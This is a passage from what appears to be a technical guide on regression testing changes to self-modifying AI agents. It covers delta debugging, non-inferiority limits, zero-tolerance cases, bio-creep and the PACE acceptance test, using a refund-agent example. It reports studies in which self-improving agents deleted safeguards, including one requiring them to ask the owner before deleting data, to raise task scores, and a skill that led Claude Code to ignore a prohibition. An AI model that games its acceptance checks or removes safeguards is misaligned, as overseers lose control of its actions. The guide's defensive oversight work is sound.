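A and B fail together without C, so C is not needed for the harm. The difference between 14 and 15 is well within normal variation. Testing A and B separately is necessary even though reviewers approved both, because the reviewers may not have used these cases. Neither fails on its own, so this is a compositional failure. The search took five extra versions, or 100 runs.

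The shop could now drop change B, or rewrite it so that the agent skips the question only when the customer has typed the account number in the same conversation. Either choice creates a new candidate, which has to go through the whole frozen set. This includes the version with A and C, which has passed only these 20 cases.

### Searching among many changes

With three changes there are only eight versions, and the shop tested seven of them. With eight changes there are 256. Suppose that the harm comes from changes 3 and 6 together, and that the team has already tested the incumbent and the full candidate:

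| Method | Extra versions | Runs, at 20 cases each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial: test every version | 254 | 5,080 | The cost doubles with every further change |
| Test every pair | 28 | 560 | Misses harm that needs three changes |
| Remove one change at a time | 8 | 160 | Can find nothing if there are two separate causes |
| Simple halving | 3 | 60 | Can blame an innocent change |
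| Halving that allows for combinations | 7 | 140 | Assumes that adding changes never hides the harm |

Full factorial testing is the only method here that measures every interaction, including cases where one change repairs another. It is practical for two or three changes, and Zhang and colleagues used it for their pairs and triples.

In removal, the team starts with the failing candidate and takes out one change at a time, putting each back before taking out the next. Removing either change 3 or change 6 stops the harm, while removing any other change makes no difference. The method finds a harmful combination of three changes just as easily. But if changes 1 and 2 together also caused the same harm, removing any single change would leave one harmful pair in place, and no change would appear responsible. The team can avoid this by leaving a change out whenever the harm continues without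 it. After eight tests, the remaining changes are one complete cause, and the team can repeat the search for others once it has dealt with that one.

Simple halving is the fastest method and works well when one change is responsible. The tester adds half the changes to the incumbent and, if that version passes, searches the other half. Here, the harm requires both change 3 and change 6. Changes 1 to 4 pass because 6 is absent, so the tester turns to 5 to 8. Changes 5 and 6 pass because 3 is absent, which leaves 7 and 8. Change 7 passes, so the tester wrongly concludes that the unrelated change 8 causes the harm.

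Halving fails in a less obvious way when the tester keeps the changes in their order of arrival. For example, if changes 3 and 6 together cause the harm, changes 1 to 4 pass, 1 to 6 fail and 1 to 5 pass, so the tester blames change 6. Removing it stops the harm, but the tester doesn't learn that change 3 was involved and could combine in the same way with a later change.

Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, gives a version of halving that handles combinations, called delta debugging. If both halves pass separately, the cause must involve changes from each. The method then searches one half while keeping all of the other half active, and afterwards does the reverse. Zeller works through this same example:

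| Test | Changes active | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Pass |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | Pass, so the cause involves both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | Pass |
| 4 | 3 to 8 | Fail |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | Fail, so change 3 is needed |
| 6 | 1 to 6 | Fail |
| 7 | 1 to 5 | Pass, so change 6 is needed |

If the harm needed all eight changes, the search would take 14 tests. If only one change is responsible, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes. Zeller used the method to find a single responsible change in a new release of a program with 178,000 changed lines of code.

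Delta debugging relies on assumptions that may not hold for an agent. It assumes that once a set of changes causes harm, adding more changes never removes the harm, but another change to an agent may restore a safeguard that prevents it. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) proposes estimating how likely this assumption is to hold. Zeller's basic method also assumes that every partial version can run. If one change adds a tool and another adds an instruction to use it, a version with only the instruction may not work, so it makes sense to keep the two together during the search.

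The search can also go wrong by chance. If the harmful pair causes a failure in 70% of runs and the tester runs each version only once, a version containing the pair has a 30% chance of passing. Zeller's search includes three such versions, so the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34%. With 20 cases per version, a version containing the pair will almost certainly fail at least once.

Google's engineers face the same difficulty with software tests that fail at random. Johnston and Nickell (2021), in *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding*, note that simple halving is unreliable with such tests, while repeating the test for every version takes a lot of computing time. They propose a statistical model that accounts for how often the test has failed at random before. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, a study of more than 13,000 test failures at Google, describes an algorithm that also considers which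 changes are most likely to be at fault. The algorithm located faulty changes more accurately than ordinary halving.

### Testing changes one at a time or in batches

A team can test and activate each change before starting on the next, or it can collect several and test them together. When changes go live one at a time, a new failure must involve the latest change, which makes the cause easier to find, but each change needs its own full test. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) points out that 50 changes needing the same tests can share one run. This saves 49 runs if the batch passes, but if it fails, someone has to search for the cause.

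Batches therefore work best when few changes are bad. If changes don't interact and each has a 1% chance of failing, a batch of eight will pass 92% of the time. In the replay tests by Tayebati and colleagues, 26% of the proposed rules fixed their original failure but damaged a protected case. At that rate, a batch of eight would pass only 9% of the time. It makes sense to review each change in isolation first, since it takes little effort to remove those that are bad on their own, and then to batch the rest.

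Mozilla tests changes to its Firefox browser in batches to catch slowdowns, and at most about 1% of the changes cause one. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026), in *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, trained models to predict which changes were risky, then simulated testing those sooner and in smaller batches. Compared with a simulation of Mozilla's existing practice, this reduced test runs by 32% without lengthening the average time to find the responsible change. The predictions were only moderately accurate, and the models' final test data contained just 15 harmful changes.

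A team could apply the same idea to an agent by testing new tools in small batches and minor wording changes in larger ones. The team would still need to judge carefully which changes are minor, since a similar skill with different instructions was enough to make Claude Code ignore a prohibition.

### Replay, fresh runs and live traffic

Replay reruns a recorded session with a different version of the system. The session is realistic, and the team can compare the two versions on the same request. But the recording stops being useful when the candidate behaves differently from the incumbent. For example, in a recorded refund, the customer confirms an account because the incumbent asked. If the candidate issues the refund without asking, the customer's next recorded reply makes no sense.

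A fresh run avoids this by using a simulated customer and bank that respond to whatever the agent does. Someone has to build the simulation, and if the simulated customers always notice a wrong account number, the test will make the agent look safer than it is.

Replay is impossible when the team cannot restore the conditions of the original session. On Terminal-Bench, Tayebati and colleagues would have had to rebuild and rerun the task environment for every proposed rule. Their harness instead relied on monitoring later sessions, which gave little protection because it rejected no rules in four runs. On AppWorld, where replay made up 84% to 90% of the validation, the harness rejected most proposed rules. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so replay may not explain the whole difference.

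Across all the experiments, the agent with the harness cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agent, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. Most of the delay came from grading the agent's work after each turn while the agent waited. A shadow test before activation also uses computing time, but it does not keep users waiting.

Mirroring live traffic means running every copied request a second time. It also works poorly for conversations, because users reply to the incumbent and the candidate soon receives replies to messages it didn't send. The frozen set, which has known right answers, is therefore a better basis for the decision. Live traffic is more useful for finding new kinds of request to add to the set.

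### Self-Harness as a published example

The Self-Harness experiments are an example of such a test. They included Terminal-Bench, where fresh runs were possible even though replay was not. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks before the first round and kept the tasks, model, graders and budget the same throughout. Every task started in a fresh environment, and each version attempted it twice. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, they used 67 held-in and 33 held-out tasks, so each version had 200 runs.

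The acceptance rule described earlier compares total passes across both attempts, so one lucky run has less influence. The procedure also rejects a change that modifies nothing or prevents the agent from running. For each version tested, it records which parts of the harness changed, the results on both sets of tasks, the number of attempts and the decision.

It lacks an acceptance test for the merged version. If the model proposes four changes in one round, testing the incumbent and each change separately on SWE-bench Verified takes 5 × 200 = 1,000 runs.

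Testing the merged version too would add only 200 runs, all in the last round, because the procedure already scores each earlier merged version at the start of the next round. The procedure could apply the acceptance rule to those results before activating the merged version, and keep the old version if the merged one failed.

In the published experiments, merging caused no overall loss of performance. Across three models and three benchmarks, all nine final harnesses completed more held-in and held-out tasks than their starting versions. But the experiments measured task completion, not safety, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stricter test.

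## Setting the safety-regression threshold for one decision

The shop runs the incumbent and candidate versions of the refund agent once each on all 400 cases in its frozen set. The incumbent passes 384. The candidate fails 14 of those but passes 10 that the incumbent failed, so it passes 380. The overall pass rate falls from 96% to 95%. The shop had set a limit of a two-point drop, so by that limit alone the candidate could go live.

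All 14 new failures are refunds sent to closed accounts, which the shop has already traced to changes A and B:

| Cases | Number | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning customer has changed banks | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| All others | 380 | 364 | 374 |
| Total | 400 | 384 | 380 |

### Why safety needs its own limit

The candidate could have failed all 20 of these cases and still lost only one point overall, if it had also fixed the 16 cases that the incumbent fails. Each type of harm, which the frozen set already scores separately, therefore also needs its own limit that gains elsewhere cannot offset, because better service for some customers does not return another customer's money.

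Sometimes the gain even comes from removing the safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents that clear old entries from a simulated operations service. Four written safeguards protected entries still in use, and one of them told the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything. Agents had only three steps per task, so following the safeguards left few for the work. One model completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. A test that checked only for a significant rise in task success approved deleting the instruction to ask the owner in 15 of 20 proposals.

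Those gains were real, so testing task success more thoroughly would not have helped. In a related experiment, all six agents tested on batches of 20 tasks kept enough safeguards to stay safe. With batches of 40, none of the six did, because the larger batches could detect the smaller gains from deleting safeguards that reduced task success less.

An average can also hide large losses in ordinary performance. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that kept any change that raised their average score. Depending on the model and benchmark, the accepted changes made the agent fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks it could already solve.

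### Choosing the limit before the test

The limit should depend on how much harm the shop can accept in real use. Percentages of the whole test set are a poor guide, because the set contains a much larger share of difficult cases than the shop normally sees. Suppose 30 returning customers who have changed banks are due a refund each month. A 70-point loss on these cases means about 21 more misdirected refunds a month. If the shop can accept at most one more a month, its limit for this type of harm is 1/30, or 3.3 points. With 20 test cases of this type, one additional failure is a five-point loss, which exceeds that limit.

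The shop should also decide in advance how to group the cases, how many times to run them, how confident it needs to be, and when it may discard a run. Otherwise, someone who wants the candidate to pass can regroup the cases after seeing the results. For example, the 14 failures are a 70% failure rate among customers who changed banks, but would be only a 14% rate among a broader group of 100 returning customers.

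*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines such a limit as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and notes that medical-trial regulators also require researchers to set it before seeing the data. Its own limit for accuracy is two points, the smallest difference its comparison can detect. For safety, test size is a bad reason to choose a particular limit. If a test cannot detect the loss that matters, the team should add cases rather than loosen the limit.

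### Three ways to read the same result

The shop's overall limit of two points could mean any of three things:

| Rule | Activate if | Result for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drop | The drop in the test is within the limit | Pass, with a drop of 1 point |
| No significant drop | The test finds no statistically significant drop | Pass, because chance could easily explain the drop |
| Non-inferiority | The data rule out a drop larger than the limit | Fail, because the true drop could be 3 points |

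The measured-drop rule does not account for chance. In a test like this one, a candidate that is really three points worse would show a drop of two points or less about one time in five.

The no-significant-drop rule does account for chance, but it passes the candidate unless there is strong evidence of a drop. The two versions differ on 24 cases, and 14 of these are losses for the candidate. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 24 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and 14 or more losses would occur 27% of the time. That is well above the usual 5% cutoff, so the drop is not significant.

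This rule rewards small tests. Suppose a candidate breaks 6% of cases and fixes none. A drop becomes significant only after five losses without a gain, and a small test will rarely contain that many:

| Cases tested | Chance that the bad candidate passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99% |
| 40 | 91% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 400 | Almost 0 |

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that "failure to detect a difference is not equivalence." If changes were approved whenever tests found no safety regression, a team could improve its chances of approval by testing less.

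*Non-inferiority* puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Let b be the number of cases it breaks, c the number it fixes and n the total. The measured loss is (b − c)/n, or one point here. Because both versions ran on the same cases, the standard error of the loss depends mainly on how many cases they handled differently:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(24 − 16/400) / 400 ≈ 1.2 points.

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 1.0 + 1.645 × 1.2, or about 3.0 points. This is above two, so the candidate fails. The test cannot rule out a loss of more than two points, though it does not prove one. If the shop ran each case several times, it would first average the runs for each case, then calculate the standard error from the 400 average differences.

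Medical researchers use the same approach to check whether a lighter treatment works nearly as well as a standard one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a two-sided 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The upper end of that interval, which is also the one-sided 95% bound, was below the limit of eight points, so the researchers accepted the lower dose as non-inferior.

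Showing non-inferiority requires a lot of data. If the rates of gains and losses stayed the same, the shop would need about 1,600 cases to bring the upper bound down to two points. Even a candidate that was exactly as good as the incumbent, but handled 6% of cases differently, would have only about a 50% chance of passing with 400 cases. About 930 cases would raise that to 80%. *CoVeR* (2026) pooled 2,911 questions to check whether a cheaper search agent matched a more expensive one within a two-point limit.

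A good candidate can fail if it is tested on too few cases. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared agents on 15 tasks and allowed a reward loss of at most 0.10. The measured difference was almost zero, but the 95% interval ran from −0.089 to +0.100. Four of the six variants failed only because their intervals were too wide, which is no evidence that they were harmful. The experiment included 90 paired runs, but the sample size for the analysis was 15 tasks, because repeating a task adds no new kinds of situation.

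### Rare and severe harms

The standard-error formula breaks down when the two versions rarely differ. If they never differ, it gives zero, as if the test had proved them identical. For rare harms it is better to use the earlier formula for missing a harm in reverse, and ask how high the true failure rate p could be when n cases produce no failures. The 95% bound is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

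| Cases without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 89 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Suppose the shop rewrites change B and the new candidate passes all 20 cases of customers who changed banks. That candidate could still send about four of the 30 monthly refunds to closed accounts. To show that it meets the 3.3-point limit, it must pass 89 different cases without a failure.

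Comparing two low failure rates takes even more data. According to So and colleagues, about 200 test cases would give an 80% chance of catching a new harm that occurs 0.8% of the time, if a single occurrence is enough to reject the change. Telling a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% would take about 700 runs of each version. For harms that the incumbent never causes, rejecting a candidate after one occurrence therefore takes fewer tests than comparing rates.

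A *zero-tolerance case* is a test that keeps the incumbent in use if the candidate fails it in any run, whatever else has improved. It suits harms that no gain could justify, such as paying a refund into a stranger's account. It only blocks candidates that cause the harm during the test. A candidate that makes the mistake in 5% of runs still has an 81% chance of passing all four runs if it is tested four times.

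Passing also does not show that the candidate has kept its spare safeguards. In one study, So and colleagues deleted safeguards that stopped an agent from using another person's login. The deletion caused new harm in 1.6% of runs when the remaining safeguards were enough, compared with 42% when they were not. A test of four such tasks would detect the smaller effect in about 6% of decisions. One remedy they tried was to remove each remaining safeguard in turn and require the agent to stay safe every time, which took 30 extra runs per safeguard.

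Zero-tolerance cases can also block good candidates, so the list should be short. If an agent is safe in 99.9% of runs and the shop runs 100 such cases four times each, it will reject the agent about a third of the time.

Some tests fail because a sandbox crashed or a grader timed out. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a predefined procedure to repair and rerun them. Teams running zero-tolerance cases need a similar rule. Without one, they may be tempted to rerun a case until it passes, and a candidate that fails half the time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

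### Published acceptance rules

The strictest published rule is the 0.05 limit that Tayebati and colleagues apply to every measure in every replayed case. They also require the measure that prompted the change to rise by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions. But they replay at most five sessions, so their rule would catch the refund problem only if one of those sessions involved a customer who had changed banks.

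The threshold can also reject harmless changes. Five sessions with four measures each give 20 comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of falling by 0.05 through luck, the threshold would reject a harmless change 64% of the time. The researchers did not measure how a different threshold would change their results.

The Self-Harness rule by Zhang and colleagues is looser, because gains can offset losses within each of its two groups of tasks. Its only allowance for chance is repeating the tasks. In a setting where deleting a safeguard had almost no effect on task success, So and colleagues tested a similar rule with one attempt per task. It accepted 44% of the proposed deletions, compared with 4% for a paired significance test.

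*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a "paired 2σ test" as part of the gold standard for evaluating harness changes. The test comes from Luo and colleagues' HarnessBank, which Zhou calls by an earlier name, GSME. The test averages three attempts at each task, takes the difference between the two versions, and accepts the candidate for further testing only if the average gain is at least 1.96 standard errors. Zhou's own system instead ranks candidates by their average score minus half a standard error.

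A superiority test checks whether the candidate is better, whereas a non-inferiority test checks whether it could be much worse. Requiring superiority therefore makes approval harder when the test is small. For example, Luo and colleagues did not count a gain of 5.1 points on 26 software tasks as established, because it was 0.78 standard errors. But a candidate with enough gains can pass a superiority test despite serious losses.

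SAGE limits this by counting gains and losses case by case, and losses can be weighted more heavily than gains. It accepts a change only if the gains outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain, and it caps the share of previously solved cases that a change may break. Five gains and three losses are not enough even with equal weights, but eight gains and no losses are.

None of these rules would accept the refund candidate if they saw all 400 results, because it passes fewer cases overall. Suppose instead that the incumbent passed only 340 cases, and the candidate broke the same 14 but fixed 40:

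| Rule | Result with 14 broken and 40 fixed |
|---|---|
| Tayebati and colleagues | Reject, if one of the 14 is replayed |
| Zhang and colleagues, Self-Harness | Accept, if neither group has a net loss |
| Luo and colleagues, two-sigma test | Accept, with a gain of 3.6 standard errors |
| Wang and colleagues, SAGE | Accept with equal weights, if the cap is above 4.1% |

The 14 failures are 4.1% of the cases the incumbent solved, but 70% of the cases where a customer had changed banks. A cap like SAGE's would therefore work better if applied separately to each type of harm. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) requires a minimum gain on the current batch of tasks and allows no recent batch to lose more than a set tolerance. A team could adapt this rule by replacing the recent batches with groups of cases, one for each type of harm.

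### Blocking good changes or admitting bad ones

With a fixed number of cases, a rule that blocks more bad changes also blocks more good ones. Using batches of 40 tasks, So and colleagues found that a significance test at the 5% level accepted a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, while a rule that accepted any higher score did so in 96%. Relaxing the significance level to 20% let the test accept the gain in 54% of decisions, but it then also accepted 17% of the deletions of redundant safeguards.

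*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) shows that accepting every change that raises the score is risky. In experiments with small models solving arithmetic problems, 30% to 42% of the changes accepted this way brought no real improvement, and 10% to 33% made the agent worse. Two paired tests accepted only the one real improvement. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, the PACE test captured 14 points on average.

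The shop can test a wrongly blocked change again with more cases, but if it approves a change that misdirects a refund, it may never recover the money. It therefore makes sense to require non-inferiority for safety and accept weaker evidence that a change is useful.

Each additional safety limit also makes it harder for a good candidate to pass. With ten types of harm and a 90% chance of passing each one, a good candidate has only a 35% chance of passing them all, if the results are independent. The solution is to test the most important types with more cases rather than combine unrelated harms, which would again let one hide another.

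*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strict rule can eventually block all further improvement. Under the paper's rule, a candidate passes only if its gain on the tasks the incumbent fails is larger than the largest loss allowed on the other tasks plus measurement error. The refund agent fails 4% of its cases, so a candidate can gain at most four points. If the rule allows performance on the other 96% to change by two points, the candidate must gain more than 1.9 points even with perfect measurement. If measurement error adds more than 2.1 points, no candidate can pass. The paper suggests measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst allowed. The rule suits overall performance better than safety because it lets gains offset losses.

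### Who may grant an exception

An exception is sometimes reasonable. If strangers have found a way to trick the incumbent into paying them, a candidate that stops this may be safer to run even if it narrowly misses another limit. The shop should first consider whether it can switch off refunds while it fixes the problem.

The system must not be able to grant itself an exception or change the limit. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system whose changes must show a verified gain and which cannot edit the criteria for accepting them. A named person who is accountable for the harm in question, such as the shop's head of payments, should decide on any exception or change to the limit, with approval from a second person. The people who proposed or supervised the system change should not make this decision, since they have an interest in seeing it go live.

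Whoever grants an exception should record the measured loss, its upper bound, the reason for the exception and its expiry date. The exception should cover one candidate and leave the limit unchanged, because each exception affects what later candidates are compared with. Stopping a candidate should require less authority than letting one through, so that doubts like those of OpenAI's testers about GPT-4o can delay a launch.

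Zero-tolerance cases should have no exceptions. If someone thinks one of these cases or its grader is wrong, the shop should correct the evaluation set and test both versions again.

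## Controlling errors and gradual decline over many changes

Even if each candidate change is allowed to cause only a limited loss, the losses can add up without limit over a year of approvals. The test results also become less reliable over that year, because new changes increasingly suit the same fixed test cases.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the original version of an agent handles 98% of its safety cases correctly. The limit is a loss of two points, and each of ten changes really costs one point. If the team compares every candidate only with the version before it, all ten pass:

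| Version | Safety score | Loss from previous version | Loss from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | | |
| After change 1 | 97% | 1 point | 1 point |
| After change 2 | 96% | 1 point | 2 points |
| After change 3 | 95% | 1 point | 3 points |
| After change 10 | 88% | 1 point | 10 points |

This is *gradual decline*, a large total loss made up of many small losses that are each within the limit. With a limit of ε per change, n changes can add up to a loss of nε. In Wei and colleagues' theory of changing harnesses, the most a system can lose on an earlier group of tasks is likewise the sum of the losses permitted at each later change. Measuring each change more accurately does not prevent this, because every loss in the table is real and within the limit.

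The team can prevent this by keeping the original version as a fixed baseline and applying the limit to the total loss:

s(original) − s(candidate) ≤ ε.

The third change then fails because it would bring the total loss to three points. The first two changes have used up the allowance, so later changes have to regain some points before the team can accept another loss. A similar comparison with the unmodified agent exposed the slow decline on AppWorld described earlier.

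### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical researchers use the term *bio-creep* for the gradual decline that can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies whether the same would happen to diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps modifying.

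One study simulated several approval policies. Each model had two scores, sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition whom the model detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model clears). To pass, a modified model had to be better on one score and at most five points worse on the other.

In one simulation, every proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two scores took turns. Each proposal met the rule, but any two in a row left the model worse on both scores. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The average sensitivity of the final models was:

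| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then swings |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest model produced bio-creep. Over about nine approvals, sensitivity fell by seven points and specificity by about as much. Comparing only with the original model prevented this but worked poorly once the models had improved. In the second simulation, the original's sensitivity was only about 70%, so a model could lose most of the later gains and still pass. That policy approved about 42 changes, many of which made the model worse.

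Comparing each candidate with every approved model worked in both simulations. This policy tests the candidate against the approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a period of 15 rounds, but it slows improvement. When every proposal was four points better than the current model, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run, compared with 77.1% for the policy that tested candidates against only the latest model. Both ended at about 80%.

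These policies assume that the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the best model changed over time, the strict policy had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never changing the model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this weakness. Testing every version on the same frozen set of cases avoids part of the problem, at least until those cases become outdated.

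A team can get most of the benefit by comparing each new version of its agent with the original and with the best version so far. The comparison with the original limits the total loss, and the comparison with the best version protects gains made since then.

### When to move the baseline

Feng and colleagues also tested a policy that separates approved models from *benchmarks*. An approved model may be slightly worse than earlier ones on some measure, but a new benchmark needs statistically convincing evidence that it is at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one. The baseline should therefore only improve.

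Suppose the agent's original version scores 98% and a later one scores 99%. If candidates may score at most two points below the baseline, making the later version the baseline raises the lowest acceptable score from 96% to 97%. This protects the gain but leaves less room for future trade-offs. If the 99% was partly luck, the higher minimum will also block good candidates, so the team should first confirm the score on cases that weren't used to choose that version.

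Moving the baseline down is more dangerous. If the team adopts a 96% version as the baseline, the lowest acceptable score becomes 94%. If the team did this after every approval, it would be comparing each candidate only with its predecessor. Lowering the baseline should therefore require the same approval as an exception to the limit, and the record should still show the total loss since the first version.

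Sometimes the team has to replace the original version, for example when a provider withdraws the model it runs on. Before that happens, the team can run the original and its replacement on the same cases and carry over the difference. If the replacement is one point worse, only one point of the two-point allowance remains.

Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. An agent that changes every week would probably need these reviews more often. Each review would also be a good time to decide whether to move the baseline.

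### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*, a list of modifications they intend to make. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; newer version issued August 2025) describes what the plan should contain.

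Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should, where applicable, plan to test the entire device after each modification and also test the planned modifications "in aggregate". They should compare the newly modified device with both the original and the last modified version, using acceptance criteria set in advance. The bio-creep simulations support these comparisons.

Manufacturers should also assess the benefits and risks of each modification on its own, discuss how making one affects another, and describe the cumulative effect of making them all. This is meant to show that the combination is unlikely to add unaddressed risks. These are recommendations, not legal requirements, and a written discussion of interactions is weaker evidence than a test of the combined device.

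The approach only partly suits self-modifying agents, because it depends on knowing the modifications beforehand. The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. It will consider plans in which software makes the modifications automatically, and it suggests limiting what that software may change. An agent's team could authorise certain kinds of change in advance, such as new wording in a skill that doesn't move money, and still test the combined candidate against both earlier versions.

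### How repeated use wears out a test set

A fixed baseline does not help if the scores become misleading. Every time the team tests a candidate, the result reveals a little about the cases in the frozen set. If later changes build on whatever passed, they become fitted to those cases without improving the agent's real work. This is *adaptive overfitting*, and it can happen even if the system never sees the cases.

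Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a deliberately extreme developer in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. The developer started with the best possible model, so every modification made it worse, and tested 50 modifications on the same 100 cases. After each test, the developer learned only whether the modification had passed. If it had passed, the next modification went further in the same direction.

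Although each test had an error rate of only 10%, the developer got at least one harmful modification approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's ability to tell positive cases from negative ones had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it had actually fallen by an average of 0.025.

Two classic remedies from 2015 give the developer less information about each result. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the scores. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed rounding them coarsely, so that the developer doesn't act on small differences, which are often luck. According to Feng and colleagues, the methods that guarantee protection in these ways need very large test sets, which are often unavailable in medicine. A shop with 400 refund cases would also have too few.

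Reporting only pass or fail is the coarsest form of rounding. It still reveals something, but the amount is easy to calculate. The first candidate is fixed, the second can depend on whether the first passed, and the third can depend on both results. Over T tests, there are

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1

candidates that the developer might submit. Ten tests give 1,023. To keep the total chance of a wrong approval below 5%, a simple correction divides 5% by 1,023 and allows each test an error rate of about 0.005%. Dividing by ten would not be enough, because it counts only the candidates that the developer did submit.

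Such a strict correction blocks many good changes. Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful versions that carry the unused error allowance over to later tests whenever a modification is approved. These versions also account for the fact that successive modifications are usually similar. In a simulation with 800 cases, 15 tests and mostly beneficial modifications, the simple correction approved two modifications on average, while the improved methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5. The best of them requires the developer to say in advance how the model would probably change, which is hard when an agent invents its own changes.

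### PACE: accepting a change only on enough evidence

Many self-modifying systems use no correction and accept any change that raises the score, a rule known as greedy acceptance. ZayxShawn's PACE test replaces this rule with a running tally of evidence.

PACE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. The remaining cases are *discordant pairs*. For each of them, w = 1 if only the candidate is right and w = 0 if only the incumbent is. The tally E starts at 1, and after each discordant pair the test replaces it with

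E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is like the share of a gambler's money staked on each bet. With λ = 0.5, a win for the candidate multiplies E by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of accepting a candidate that is no better. With α = 0.05, E has to reach 20:

| Losses so far | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
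| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |

Eight straight wins are enough to bring E past 20, because 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. If the cases run out before E reaches 20, the incumbent stays.

If the two versions are equally good, each discordant pair is like a coin toss. The tally is then as likely to grow by half as to shrink by half, so its expected value stays at 1. This means it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many cases the team runs. The team can therefore check the tally after every case and stop at any time. With an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would raise the error rate.

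In ZayxShawn's experiments with small Qwen2.5 models, another model proposed one edit to the system prompt per round, and the acceptance rule used the same 40 mathematics problems every time. An accepted edit counted as a *false commit* if it did not raise accuracy on a separate set of 120 problems.

In some runs the prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, real improvement. Other runs had no large improvement to find, and the model's answers varied at random.

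| Setting | Model size | Greedy: edits accepted per run | Greedy: false commits | Greedy: accuracy | PACE: edits accepted per run | PACE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain available | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Real gain available | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No large gain | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
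| No large gain | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| No large gain | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt when there was nothing to gain. It is less certain that these changes reduced accuracy, because each setting had only three to five runs and accuracy varied a lot between them. An ordinary paired test of fixed size did as well as PACE when a real gain was available. Much of the benefit therefore comes from requiring convincing evidence before accepting a change. Unlike that test, PACE can stop early, and in those runs it needed about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

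The guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If a system proposes 200 useless candidates, each with a 5% chance of a false commit, it could still make ten false commits on average. Dividing α by 200 would keep the chance of any false commit below 5%, but E would then have to reach 4,000, which takes 21 straight wins. The guarantee also assumes that the cases did not influence the candidate. ZayxShawn reused the same 40 problems and relies on the experiments, not the theorem, to show that this did little harm.

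PACE also tests for improvement, which makes it the wrong test for a safety limit. The refund candidate in the previous section won 10 cases and lost 14, all involving closed accounts. If eight wins came first, PACE would accept the candidate before running any of its losing cases. Random order makes this very unlikely, but PACE, like any superiority test, can still accept a candidate with a serious loss if it gains enough elsewhere.

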